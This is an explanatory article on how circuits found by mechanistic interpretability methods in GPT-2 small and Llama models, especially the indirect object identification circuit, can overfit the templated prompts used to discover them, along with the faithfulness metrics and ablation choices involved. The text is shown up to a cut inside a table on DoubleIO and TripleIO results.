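# Overfitting of discovered circuits to templated prompt datasets

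## What is a circuit, and how is one found from templated prompts?

A circuit is a subset of a neural network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given task. Circuits are studied in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. To find a circuit in a language model, researchers write a set of prompts on which the model shows some behaviour, switch off parts of the model, and keep the parts that the behaviour depends on. The prompts usually come from templates, which are fixed sentences with slots for names, places or objects. A few templates can yield thousands of prompts that share only a few sentence structures. The circuit may then overfit by capturing how the model handles those structures rather than how it does the task in general, much as a regression can fit the noise in its sample.

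### The model as a graph

Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has about 120 million parameters, which is small by present standards and makes exhaustive experiments practical. Like other transformers, it reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer holds attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 heads in all.

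Every head and MLP block adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and every later component reads from that sum. Each component's input is therefore a sum of earlier outputs, and researchers can treat each term as a separate connection, or edge, from one component to a later one. The components and edges form a graph that runs from the input tokens to the output scores, and a circuit is a subgraph of it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A useful circuit is small, and Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that contained 1 to 2% of the edges and retained at least 85% of the model's performance.

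### Indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model. The task, indirect object identification (IOI), is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object.

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates. A typical template is "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]", and the model must supply the final [A]. A program fills the name slots from a list of 100 English first names and the other slots from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Each template comes in two name orders. In BABA, the indirect object is the second name mentioned, as in the example about John and Mary. In ABBA, the first two names are swapped, so the prompt opens "When Mary and John went to the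 store". The 15 templates share much of their structure. All of them introduce the two people side by side, joined by "and", and 13 end with somebody giving something (the other two end in "said to").

Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. The usual measure of success is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score (logit) for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one. The average logit difference here was 3.56.

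The experiments also need corrupted prompts, in which the correct answer changes or disappears. Wang and colleagues filled the same templates with three different names (the ABC pattern). For example, "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for" has no single right answer because no name is repeated. Hanna and colleagues kept the first two names and replaced only the second "John" with a new name, which leaves John and Mary about equally likely as answers.

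A simple algorithm solves the task:

1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Drop the name that occurs twice.
3. Output the one that remains.

The rule doesn't refer to word order or sentence type, though it is undefined when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues claim that a circuit of 26 attention heads implements the rule. They found the heads by hand, working backwards from the output and looking at each stage for earlier heads that fed the ones they had already found.

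Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", where they attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads produce much the same signal less directly. Previous-token heads first mark the token after the first "John" as the one that follows "John", and the induction heads, at the second "John", attend to that marked token. S-inhibition heads then move the signal to the last token of the prompt, where they reduce the name-mover heads' attention to John. The name-mover heads then attend mostly to Mary and copy that name to the output. Copying seems to be their general behavior. When Wang and colleagues fed them names in isolation, the input name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

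The signal that the S-inhibition heads carry has two parts, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. Position matters more, contributing about 2.31 to the logit difference in Wang and colleagues' fit, compared with about 0.99 for identity. The algorithm leaves out two negative name movers, which push against the correct answer, and eight backup name movers, which take over when the experimenters disable the regular ones. The account also omits the MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues did not study in detail.

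### Ablation and faithfulness

To test a circuit, researchers run the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, which means replacing each outside activation (the vector of numbers a component or edge passes on) with a neutral or corrupted value. The simplest replacement is zero, but zero is arbitrary and later components may depend on the usual average, so zero ablation tends to give noisy results. Mean ablation substitutes the average activation over a reference set of prompts. Resample ablation, also known as activation patching, substitutes the activation from one corrupted prompt.

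The information a mean ablation removes depends on the prompts used to compute the mean. A mean over ABC prompts removes whatever varies between them, chiefly which name appears where, and preserves whatever they share. Wang and colleagues computed the mean separately for each template to keep the grammatical role of each position fixed. The circuit therefore doesn't have to compute anything that is constant within a template, including the fact that a name comes next. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) conclude that researchers should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if they take that behavior as given.

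Faithfulness is the measure of how closely the circuit alone matches the full model. Write m(G) for the full model's average logit difference, m(C) for that of the circuit with everything else ablated, and m(∅) for that of the empty circuit, where every edge is ablated. Two formulas are in use. The older one is a plain ratio:

faithfulness = m(C) / m(G)

Wang and colleagues reported 87% on this scale. In a later replication, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) reported 3.119 for the circuit and 3.484 for the model, a ratio of 89.5%.

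More recent work mostly subtracts the empty circuit's score first:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

This version measures how much of the gap between the empty circuit and the full model a circuit covers. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4, and each corrupted prompt swaps the roles of the two people. With every edge ablated, the model in effect runs on the corrupted prompt and gives the wrong name the higher logit by the same margin, so m(∅) is −4. Five possible circuits would then score as follows.

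| Circuit's logit difference | Plain ratio | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| −2 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| −5 | −1.25 | −0.125 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.125 |

The same circuit can score one half on one scale and three quarters on the other. A negative plain ratio means that the circuit scores the wrong name above the right one, while a negative normalised score means that it does worse than no circuit at all. With ABC corruptions, m(∅) is close to zero, so the two formulas nearly agree.

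A score above 1 means the circuit beats the model at the task, which makes it a worse explanation of the model than a score of 1 would. A model with a logit difference of 4 is not well explained by a subgraph that reaches 5. Such scores typically arise when the circuit omits components that work against the correct answer, like the negative name movers. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that searching for a high logit difference can produce IOI subgraphs with values above 15, where the full model has 4.11. For this reason, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, include a score that counts distance from 1 in either direction as error. They measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and take the area between the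 resulting curve and the line at 1.

A single faithfulness score also hides variation across methods and prompts. Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit and found that its score depended on choices that papers often mention only in passing. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads, which changes what every later component receives. Ablating individual edges, which changes only what one later component receives from one earlier one, raised the median score well above 100% for the same circuit. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can come from a mix of scores above and below that value, so it is weak evidence that the circuit tracks the model on any particular prompt.

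### Automated discovery

Wang and colleagues' search took extensive manual work. Conmy and colleagues describe the routine that such studies share. Researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset of prompts and a metric, decide how finely to divide the model, and then patch activations repeatedly to remove the parts that the behaviour does not need. The three methods below automate this last step. All three start from prompts that the researcher supplies, called the discovery set, and these prompts determine which edges enter the circuit.

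ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), from Conmy and colleagues, starts with the full graph and prunes edges one at a time, working from the output back to the input. At each edge, it substitutes the activation from a corrupted prompt and measures how far the model's output probabilities move from the original ones, using KL divergence. If the divergence increases by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently, so the threshold controls the size of the circuit. In one IOI run, ACDC kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified manually. At a much lower threshold, it also kept many heads that the manual study had not listed. The IOI experiments used 50 prompts from a single template, in which two people go to the store and one gives the other a bottle of milk, with the names changed. The agreement with the manual circuit is encouraging, but a run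 on one template cannot distinguish edges needed for the task in general from edges needed only for that sentence.

ACDC needs a fresh run of the model for every edge it tests, which becomes expensive as models grow. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced as a circuit-finding algorithm, estimates all the effects at once. For each edge it takes the difference between the corrupted and the clean activation and multiplies it by the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes as that activation changes:

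score(edge) ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of the metric

Computing every term for a pair of prompts takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Syed and colleagues average the score over all clean and corrupted pairs, rank the edges by absolute score and keep the top k. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates linearly from a single point. On a task about completing Python documentation, EAP scores correlated only weakly with the true patching effects (R² of 0.27). Still, averaged over three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that people had found by hand.

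EAP-IG, from Hanna and colleagues, corrects one weakness of that straight-line estimate. If the metric is flat at the clean prompt, the gradient there is zero and EAP gives the edge a score of zero, even when a full swap would change the answer. EAP-IG uses integrated gradients, which means it blends the clean and corrupted inputs in several proportions, computes the gradient at each blend and uses the average. Five steps suffice in practice. EAP-IG did much better than EAP on subject-verb agreement (choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet"). EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, partly because EAP undervalued the edge from the input into the first MLP block. EAP-IG did not undervalue that edge. On IOI, however, with logit difference as the target, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from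 direct patching quickly passed 0.8.

EAP and EAP-IG share the step that matters most for overfitting. Each prompt gives every edge its own score, and the methods then collapse those scores into one number per edge:

score(edge) = (1/n) × (score on prompt 1 + … + score on prompt n)

The circuit consists of the edges with the highest average scores, selected by a cut-off or by a greedy search that adds one edge at a time. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the common version, which keeps the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, generally 80% or more, on held-out prompts. An edge that matters on most of the discovery set ranks high, regardless of why it matters. Averaging also relies on the assumption that every prompt is an instance of the same computation, which Rai and colleagues dispute.

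### Why researchers use templates

Natural text is awkward to use with the methods above because patching swaps the activation at one token position for the activation at the same position in another prompt. If the corrupted prompt is one token longer, the swap may put the activation for "gave" where the activation for "John" belongs. Templates keep the positions aligned as long as each filler has the same number of tokens, so Wang and colleagues chose only one-token names, places and objects.

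Templates also make it easy to build corrupted prompts. A good corrupted prompt differs from the original only in the respect under study, and a template lets the researcher change one slot and leave the rest alone. The choice of slot determines what the circuit has to explain. If the corruption replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name. Mueller and colleagues could only partly apply this approach to a set of school science questions, which share no token-level template. For these questions, their benchmark varies only the order and labels of the multiple-choice answers and omits the content changes it makes for a simpler, templated quiz.

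The correct and wrong answers should also each be a single token, because a logit difference compares two scores at one position and works neatly only in that case. Mueller and colleagues checked that every name in their IOI prompts was a single token for each model they studied. They left two models out of the arithmetic circuit tests because those models split numbers into separate digits.

IOI meets all these conditions, which partly explains why it has been used for so long. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses it on GPT-2 small, citing the easily scored one-token answer, the controlled variation of names, places, objects and syntax, and the existing literature to compare against. Strict templates are not required, though. Hanna and colleagues' subject-verb agreement prompts vary in sentence structure, and the corruption changes a plural subject to a singular one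 or the reverse.

Current work still builds on the methods of 2022 to 2024. In Mueller and colleagues' comparison, EAP-IG did best on average and plain EAP was still competitive. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark, in which the strongest entries combined several methods or filtered out components whose contribution was unstable. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to the approximation that EAP relies on. The datasets have also grown. Mueller and colleagues rebuilt the IOI prompts from 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places, compared with 15 templates and 100 names in the original, but the prompts are still made by filling slots in templates.

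## What does it mean for a circuit to overfit its prompts?

In statistics, a model overfits when it matches its sample better than it matches the population the sample was drawn from. To apply this idea to circuits, a researcher has to define the population. It could be one sentence with any names in the slots, all 15 of Wang and colleagues' templates, or every English sentence with an indirect object to identify. The same circuit can fit one of these populations well and another poorly.

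### Discovery as statistical estimation

Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a discovered circuit as an estimate. Each edge has a population score, the expected effect of corrupting that edge over all the inputs and corruptions the researcher cares about. Nobody can compute this expectation directly, so researchers average the effect over a sample of prompts, and a selection rule turns the averages into a circuit:

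- Population score: s(e) = E[effect of corrupting edge e], over pairs of clean and corrupted prompts from a distribution P
- Estimate: ŝ(e) = average effect of corrupting edge e over n pairs from P
- Circuit: C = the edges that the selection rule keeps, given all the estimates ŝ(e)

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines the estimand as the quantity that would answer the researcher's question, and the estimator as the procedure that approximates it from data. The paper argues that interpretability researchers often leave the estimand implicit and then claim more than their evidence supports. On its account, circuit discovery supports the claim that ablating particular parts of a model in a particular way changes what the model does on the prompts tested. Extending that claim to other prompts requires further argument.

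An estimate can miss the population score because an edge's effect differs from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues measured this variation in GPT-2 small with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts divided by the size of its mean. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so if an edge has a coefficient of variation of 2, its average is typically off by about 20% with 100 prompts and about 2% with 10,000. EAP's gradient-based scores had consistently higher coefficients of variation than scores from exact edge ablation, so EAP should need more prompts for the same relative precision. More prompts would not correct any bias from EAP's linear approximation.

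Selection makes the noise worse. With tens of thousands of edges, a rule that keeps the highest estimates will favour edges that happened to score well on this particular sample, and their true scores will tend to be lower. A more flexible search is more prone to this kind of error. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) raises the concern that when supervised learning is used to locate a variable inside a network, a more powerful method can more easily find something that exists only on the narrow set of inputs used for the search.

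### Three failures that share a name

A circuit can perform well on its discovery set but worse on other prompts for at least three reasons, and researchers loosely call all of them "overfitting."

One kind of overfitting is to the particular prompts used to find the circuit. The selection rule keeps some edges because of the names and objects that happened to fill the template slots, so the circuit performs worse on the same templates with new names. This is overfitting in the usual sense, and the usual remedy, a larger sample, works.

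A circuit can also overfit the templates, so that it still works on new names but fails on new wordings. For example, the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" could be reworded as "John went to the store together with Mary, and there John handed a drink to". A reader would call this the same task, but an edge that depends on the opening "When John and Mary" may no longer matter. Adding more prompts from the same templates doesn't help, because ten thousand prompts from 15 templates sample the names ten thousand times but the wording only 15 times. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview a thousand people in 15 villages, because they learn much less about the country than about those villages.

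Whether this counts as overfitting depends on what the templates are for. If the researcher means them as a sample of possible wordings of the task, it is ordinary overfitting to a sample of 15. If the researcher is only interested in those 15 sentences, there is no error unless someone makes a broader claim. In practice the sample is less informative than its size suggests, because people write templates by hand and the results resemble one another, as Wang and colleagues' templates do.

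The remaining failure is claiming that a circuit covers a wider task than the sampled prompts do. Suppose every IOI prompt in the discovery set has two people, but a researcher presents the result as the circuit for IOI in general. Even if every edge score is exact for two-person prompts, the circuit could still fail on prompts with three people. The researcher can fix this by sampling the wider task or by narrowing the claim.

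Whether a prompt differs in wording or in structure is partly a matter of judgement. A passive sentence could count as either, depending on how the researcher defined the task. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Under this definition, no circuit could be too narrow for its task. But researchers would still need to know which prompts belong to the set, and Wu, Tonin and Cevher acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to tell.

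Wu and colleagues also give two terms that roughly match the first two failures. Resampling variance is the change in the discovered circuit when researchers redraw prompts from the same distribution, and rephrasing variance is the change when they reword the prompts. Both terms refer to which edges the circuit contains, while the failures above concern how well the circuit works on new prompts. Many edges can change without making the circuit work any worse, and a circuit that stays the same across samples can still fail on every new wording.

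In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) treat these problems as one. They write that current methods overfit to the dataset, which causes circuits to change when researchers swap a few examples and to fail on unfamiliar data. In their example, a vision circuit found on photographs of crocodiles on land may do badly on crocodiles in water. But that circuit could stay exactly the same when any land photograph is swapped for another. Their method guarantees that the certified parts of a circuit stay the same under a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions in the dataset, for example five. Rewording every prompt in a dataset of 1,000 takes 1,000 substitutions, so a guarantee for five edits addresses overfitting to particular prompts but does not rule out overfitting to templates.

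### A worked example with two templates

A circuit can fit a template even without any estimation error. Suppose 80% of the discovery set uses template A and 20% uses template B. Edge a matters a lot on template A and not at all on B, while edge b matters moderately on both.

| Edge | Score on A | Score on B | Average, 80% A | Average, 50% A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.30 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| b | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

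A rule that keeps only one edge will keep edge a, and the resulting circuit does nothing on template B. With a million prompts, the averages would still be 0.24 and 0.16, and a held-out test set with the same 80/20 mix would also favour edge a. Edge a is the more important edge on this mixture, so the only mistake is to call it the circuit for the task.

The choice also depends on the share of prompts from each template, which researchers rarely think about. Edge a is chosen whenever template A supplies more than about 53% of the prompts (0.16 divided by 0.30). At an even split, edge b is chosen by a narrow margin, and the one-edge circuit then works on both templates.

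Errors from sampling noise, by contrast, become rare with enough prompts. If we add an edge c that scores 0.15 on both templates and the rule keeps two edges, the correct choice is a and b. If the scores of b and c vary independently from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.2, c will score higher than b in about 36% of samples of 100 prompts, but in fewer than one in a thousand samples of 10,000 prompts. Choosing c instead of b also does little harm, because c does nearly as much as b on either template, even though the circuits {a, b} and {a, c} have a Jaccard overlap of only one third (one shared edge out of three).

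Real circuits have room for far more than one or two edges, so a single circuit can work for two tasks. Rai and colleagues mixed pairs of tasks in equal parts and ran EAP-IG on each mixture, keeping the top 5% of edges in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One pair was arithmetic ("10 + 50 =") and entity binding, in which the model must recall which object is in which box. The circuits found on each task alone transferred badly. The arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had 0.12 on arithmetic. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on arithmetic, the same as the arithmetic circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.60 for the entity-binding circuit.

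So averaging over a mixture can keep both mechanisms when the split is even and the circuit is allowed many edges. Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% also appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A researcher who sees one faithful circuit may then describe it as one mechanism. The invented example is closer to what happens when the circuit is small or one template dominates.

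### How much do circuits change with the data?

Méloux and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much circuits depend on their data. They applied EAP-IG to GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on the IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than tasks. In greater-than, the model reads "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" and should complete the second year with a number above 42.

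They changed the data in three ways. They bootstrapped it, drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so that each resampled dataset repeats some prompts and leaves out a little over a third. They also generated new datasets from the same kind of templates. Finally, they replaced prompts with paraphrases, except in the subject-verb agreement dataset, whose prompts were generated by a grammar-based program and were as short as "The worker".

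For each kind of change, they compared the circuits pair by pair using Jaccard overlap and measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different predictions. The averages for bootstrapping and new data cover eight combinations of model and task, because the appendices have no greater-than results for GPT-2 small. The paraphrasing average covers only five, because subject-verb agreement is missing. The last two columns of the table therefore average the appendix figures over the five combinations that all three conditions share.

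| Change to the data | Jaccard overlap, as reported | Circuit error, as reported | Jaccard overlap, shared five | Circuit error, shared five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New data from the generator | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrase | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Most of paraphrasing's apparent advantage in circuit error disappears in the like-for-like columns. The reported error is 0.150 for paraphrasing and 0.300 for new data, but nearly all of that difference arises because the paraphrasing figure leaves out subject-verb agreement, where the Llama circuits had errors of about 0.75.

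Bootstrapping looks the most disruptive, which is odd because it only resamples prompts the researchers already had. Méloux and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the data sample, but the choice of dataset probably explains part of the result. In the two Llama models, EAP-IG circuits had errors of 0.65 and 0.69 on the original IOI prompts before resampling, 0.66 and 0.69 with bootstrapping, and 0.15 and 0.22 with newly generated prompts. The original prompts came from Hanna and colleagues' dataset and the new ones from Wang and colleagues' generator, so the two conditions differ in more than the type of resampling. The gap in error seems to come from the prompts themselves, and some of the gap in overlap may as well.

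The circuits were also very small, so a difference of one edge can change their Jaccard overlap a lot. The selection procedure started at 30 edges and added more only until some path connected input to output. It did not require the circuit to be faithful. On the original IOI prompts, this left seven edges in each Llama model and 20 in GPT-2 small. Two seven-edge circuits that share four edges have an overlap of 0.4 (four of ten distinct edges), about what bootstrapping gave for Llama-3.2-1B. In GPT-2 small, the IOI overlap was 0.67 under bootstrapping, 0.88 with new data and 0.89 with paraphrases. Its subject-verb agreement circuits overlapped perfectly, but each had only one edge.

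Circuits can overlap highly and still perform badly. For subject-verb agreement in the Llama models, new data gave overlaps of 0.77 and 0.80, but the circuits disagreed with the full model on about three quarters of the prompts. Méloux and colleagues saw something similar when they corrupted GPT-2 small's inputs with random noise. More noise generally made the circuits less faithful and less alike, but at the highest noise levels they became more stable while performing badly.

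For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues kept the data fixed and tried seven settings of the discovery method, varying how it scored edges, combined the scores and performed ablations. Six of the seven circuits had an error of 0.19 or 0.20, but their overlap with the median circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1. Circuits can thus differ because of the method even when the prompts stay the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that a recovered circuit may not uniquely identify the underlying mechanism.

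The study by Méloux and colleagues is limited as evidence about overfitting because it measured circuit error on the same prompts used for discovery, which they describe as common practice. The error figures therefore don't measure how well a circuit performs on new prompts. The effects of paraphrasing were also milder than later papers suggest. Wu and colleagues cite the study for the claim that paraphrased prompts can yield dramatically different circuits, and Anani and colleagues write that circuits change markedly under paraphrase. In the study, paraphrasing changed the circuits no more than fresh data did on average. On greater-than in the instruction-tuned model, it changed them considerably less, with an overlap of 0.85 for paraphrasing and 0.51 for fresh data.

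Wording can still matter. Each circuit in the study is averaged over a whole dataset, so if the datasets contain similar mixes of wordings, their circuits can agree even when the model uses different edges for different wordings. Wu and colleagues compared the circuits of individual prompts instead and found almost no overlap between some groups of templates.

### An early warning from simplified models

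*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration of the underlying worry in individual attention heads. Researchers often try to understand a head by compressing its internal vectors to a few dimensions and interpreting those dimensions, assuming that the compressed head behaves like the original. Friedman and colleagues tested this assumption by putting the compressed head back into the model.

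They trained two-layer transformers to predict the closing brackets in strings of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten levels deep. The test sets happen to match the three failures above. One had familiar nesting patterns with different bracket types, much like a template with new names. Another had unseen patterns, and a third had deeper nesting than any in training. The original models were perfect on held-out strings like those in training, almost perfect on unseen patterns, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

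When the second layer's attention vectors were compressed to four dimensions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns. It deviated considerably on unseen patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises. Replacing each vector with the nearest of a small number of typical vectors produced a similar gap. The compressed vectors seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket sat at an odd or even depth, but lose the finer detail that harder strings required.

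Friedman and colleagues also tested a simplification that did not depend on data, in which they forced the head to put all its attention on its highest-scoring position. It matched the original model on both familiar and unseen patterns, but did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting, so a researcher relying on it would have overestimated the model. A simplification that matches the model on one test of generalisation can therefore still differ from it on another.

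The pattern partly held on a more realistic task. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions, then compressed one attention head at a time. The compressed models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but there was no visible gap on Java functions with deeper nesting. The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated variable names than for whitespace and keywords. Compressing one head cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the unseen languages. That head appeared to be an induction head, a type also found in the IOI circuit.

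The comparison with circuits is loose. Friedman and colleagues compressed single heads and removed no components, though they suspected that simplifying a whole circuit at once could produce larger gaps. Their unfamiliar inputs were also unfamiliar to the model. A reworded IOI prompt is ordinary English, which GPT-2's training data contained in many forms, so it is new only relative to the researcher's discovery set. If a circuit fails on such a prompt while the model succeeds, the model's own difficulty with unfamiliar inputs can't explain the failure.

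A later paper, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), offers an explanation for the gaps. It describes a small network that computes one easy feature and one hard feature. Keeping only the top two principal components, the directions along which the network's internal vectors vary most, preserved the easy feature perfectly, but the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. More varied data might not fix this, since the hard feature can be present in every example and still account for little of the variance. Ranking edges by average effect could similarly miss an edge that has a small effect on most prompts but a decisive effect on a few.

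Other researchers have had more success applying interpretations to new data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on tasks where several rules fit the training distribution perfectly but give different answers outside it. Attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar ones. When Li and colleagues ablated those patterns, they found that some suppressed the rule they predicted, so the prediction did not depend on a correct causal account. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) does use causal features. Its method locates a mechanism on familiar prompts, including IOI, then predicts whether the model will answer a new prompt correctly by checking whether it still uses that mechanism. This is a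 weaker test than faithfulness, because the method only has to predict whether the model will be right, while a faithful circuit has to reproduce the model's output.

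## Does the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 still hold when its prompts are changed?

The published IOI circuit still gives the right name on some prompts that its three-step rule can't handle, and most of its attention heads keep their roles on them. But it no longer matches GPT-2 small, because those prompts greatly reduce the model's confidence in the answer and have little effect on the circuit. The circuit also fails to match the model on some prompts built from ordinary IOI templates. The apparent size of the mismatch depends heavily on the measure, and a few of the worst scores come from dividing by a number close to zero.

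### Repeating the other name

The three-step rule drops any name that occurs twice, so it gives no answer when both names do. Wang and colleagues used this gap to write prompts that GPT-2 small should do poorly on, by adding a short sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", to their usual templates. As a control, they added the same kind of sentence about the subject, so that John occurred three times and Mary once.

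| Prompts | Average logit difference | Probability of the correct name | Wrong name scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the indirect object | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that adding a sentence does not lower performance, so the drop comes from repeating Mary, as expected if the model relies on detecting duplicates. Yet the model still preferred Mary on more than three quarters of the prompts, even though the rule favors neither name.

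Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". Their analysis didn't cover this pattern, because it never arises in their IOI prompts or in the ABC prompts they used for ablation. All the figures in the table are for the full model, and Wang and colleagues left the circuit's behaviour on these prompts to future work.

The harm also depends on where the repeated name occurs. An informal test from August 2026 put the name inside a place name. John and Mary went to "Mary Park" in the test prompts and "Cedar Park" in the controls. Across 128 matched pairs (eight templates and 16 pairs of names), the repeat lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.84 between pairs. The model ranked Mary above John on 94.5% of the test prompts and 95.4% of the controls.

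The duplicate-token heads still detected the repeated name. At the "Mary" of "Mary Park", they put a little over half of their attention on the earlier "Mary", compared with almost none at "Cedar". The S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John", although two of them shifted noticeably towards the park. A duplicate signal alone is therefore not enough to suppress a name. This experiment mainly tests the model, since it involved no ablation and gives no faithfulness score for the circuit.

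### DoubleIO and TripleIO

Nainani and colleagues ran the circuit itself on prompts of this kind. They wanted to know whether a model that handles a new prompt format reuses the same components in the same way, uses them differently, or switches to other components.

They wrote two variants of the standard prompt. DoubleIO inserts a sentence such as "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so both names occur twice. TripleIO adds another, such as "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary occurs three times and John twice. In both variants, the three-step rule removes both names and has nothing left to output. They generated 200 prompts each for the original type and the two variants, and tested Wang and colleagues' circuit on them with mean ablation. Faithfulness here is simply the circuit's score divided by the full model's.

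| Prompts | Model | Circuit | Circuit minus model | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | −0.365 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | +0.604 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | +1.947 | 2.586 |

The model's logit difference is almost two thirds lower on TripleIO than on the original prompts, while the circuit's is slightly higher. The circuit has near-perfect accuracy on all three prompt sets, so a researcher who checked only accuracy might have concluded that it transfers. Faithfulness reveals the problem because it compares the circuit with the model, which performs worse on the new prompts.

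Nainani and colleagues write that GPT-2 small prefers the correct name about 89% of the time on DoubleIO. That figure seems to be the probability implied by a logit difference of 2.118 when only two names are possible, 1/(1 + e^−2.118), rather than the share of prompts on which the model prefers the correct name. The logit difference was also higher than on Wang and colleagues' prompts, where it averaged 1.23, although both sets add one sentence about Mary. The choice of templates evidently affects how much a repeated name lowers even the full model's performance.

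### How ablation gives away the answer

The circuit beats the model because of a side effect of ablation that Nainani and colleagues call S2 Hacking. S2 is their label for the second occurrence of the subject, here the second "John", and IO2 is the second "Mary". The effect arises in five steps:

1. On the original prompts only John is repeated, so S2 is the only token with an important path into the duplicate-token heads. Wang and colleagues' circuit includes this path and leaves out the corresponding paths from other tokens.
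2. Mean ablation cuts every path outside the circuit, which on a DoubleIO prompt includes the path from IO2.
3. The duplicate-token heads can then pass on the fact that John is repeated but not the fact that Mary is.
4. The induction and S-inhibition heads receive this one-sided signal and steer the name-mover heads away from John.
5. The name-mover heads attend to Mary and copy her name to the output.

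In the full model, both signals pass through and compete. Nainani and colleagues measured this competition in each head with a confidence ratio, which divides the head's attention to the token that helps the correct answer by its attention to the token that hurts it. For an S-inhibition head, attending to S2 helps because it suppresses John, while attending to IO2 hurts. The table labels heads by layer and number, so 8.6 is head 6 in layer 8.

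| Head | Role | In the full model | In the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | Roughly equal | Favours the repeated John |
| 5.5, 5.9 | Induction | Roughly equal | Favours the repeated John |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | Roughly equal | Favours the repeated John by more than two to one |
| 7.3, 7.9 | S-inhibition | Strongly favours the repeated John | Favours it even more |
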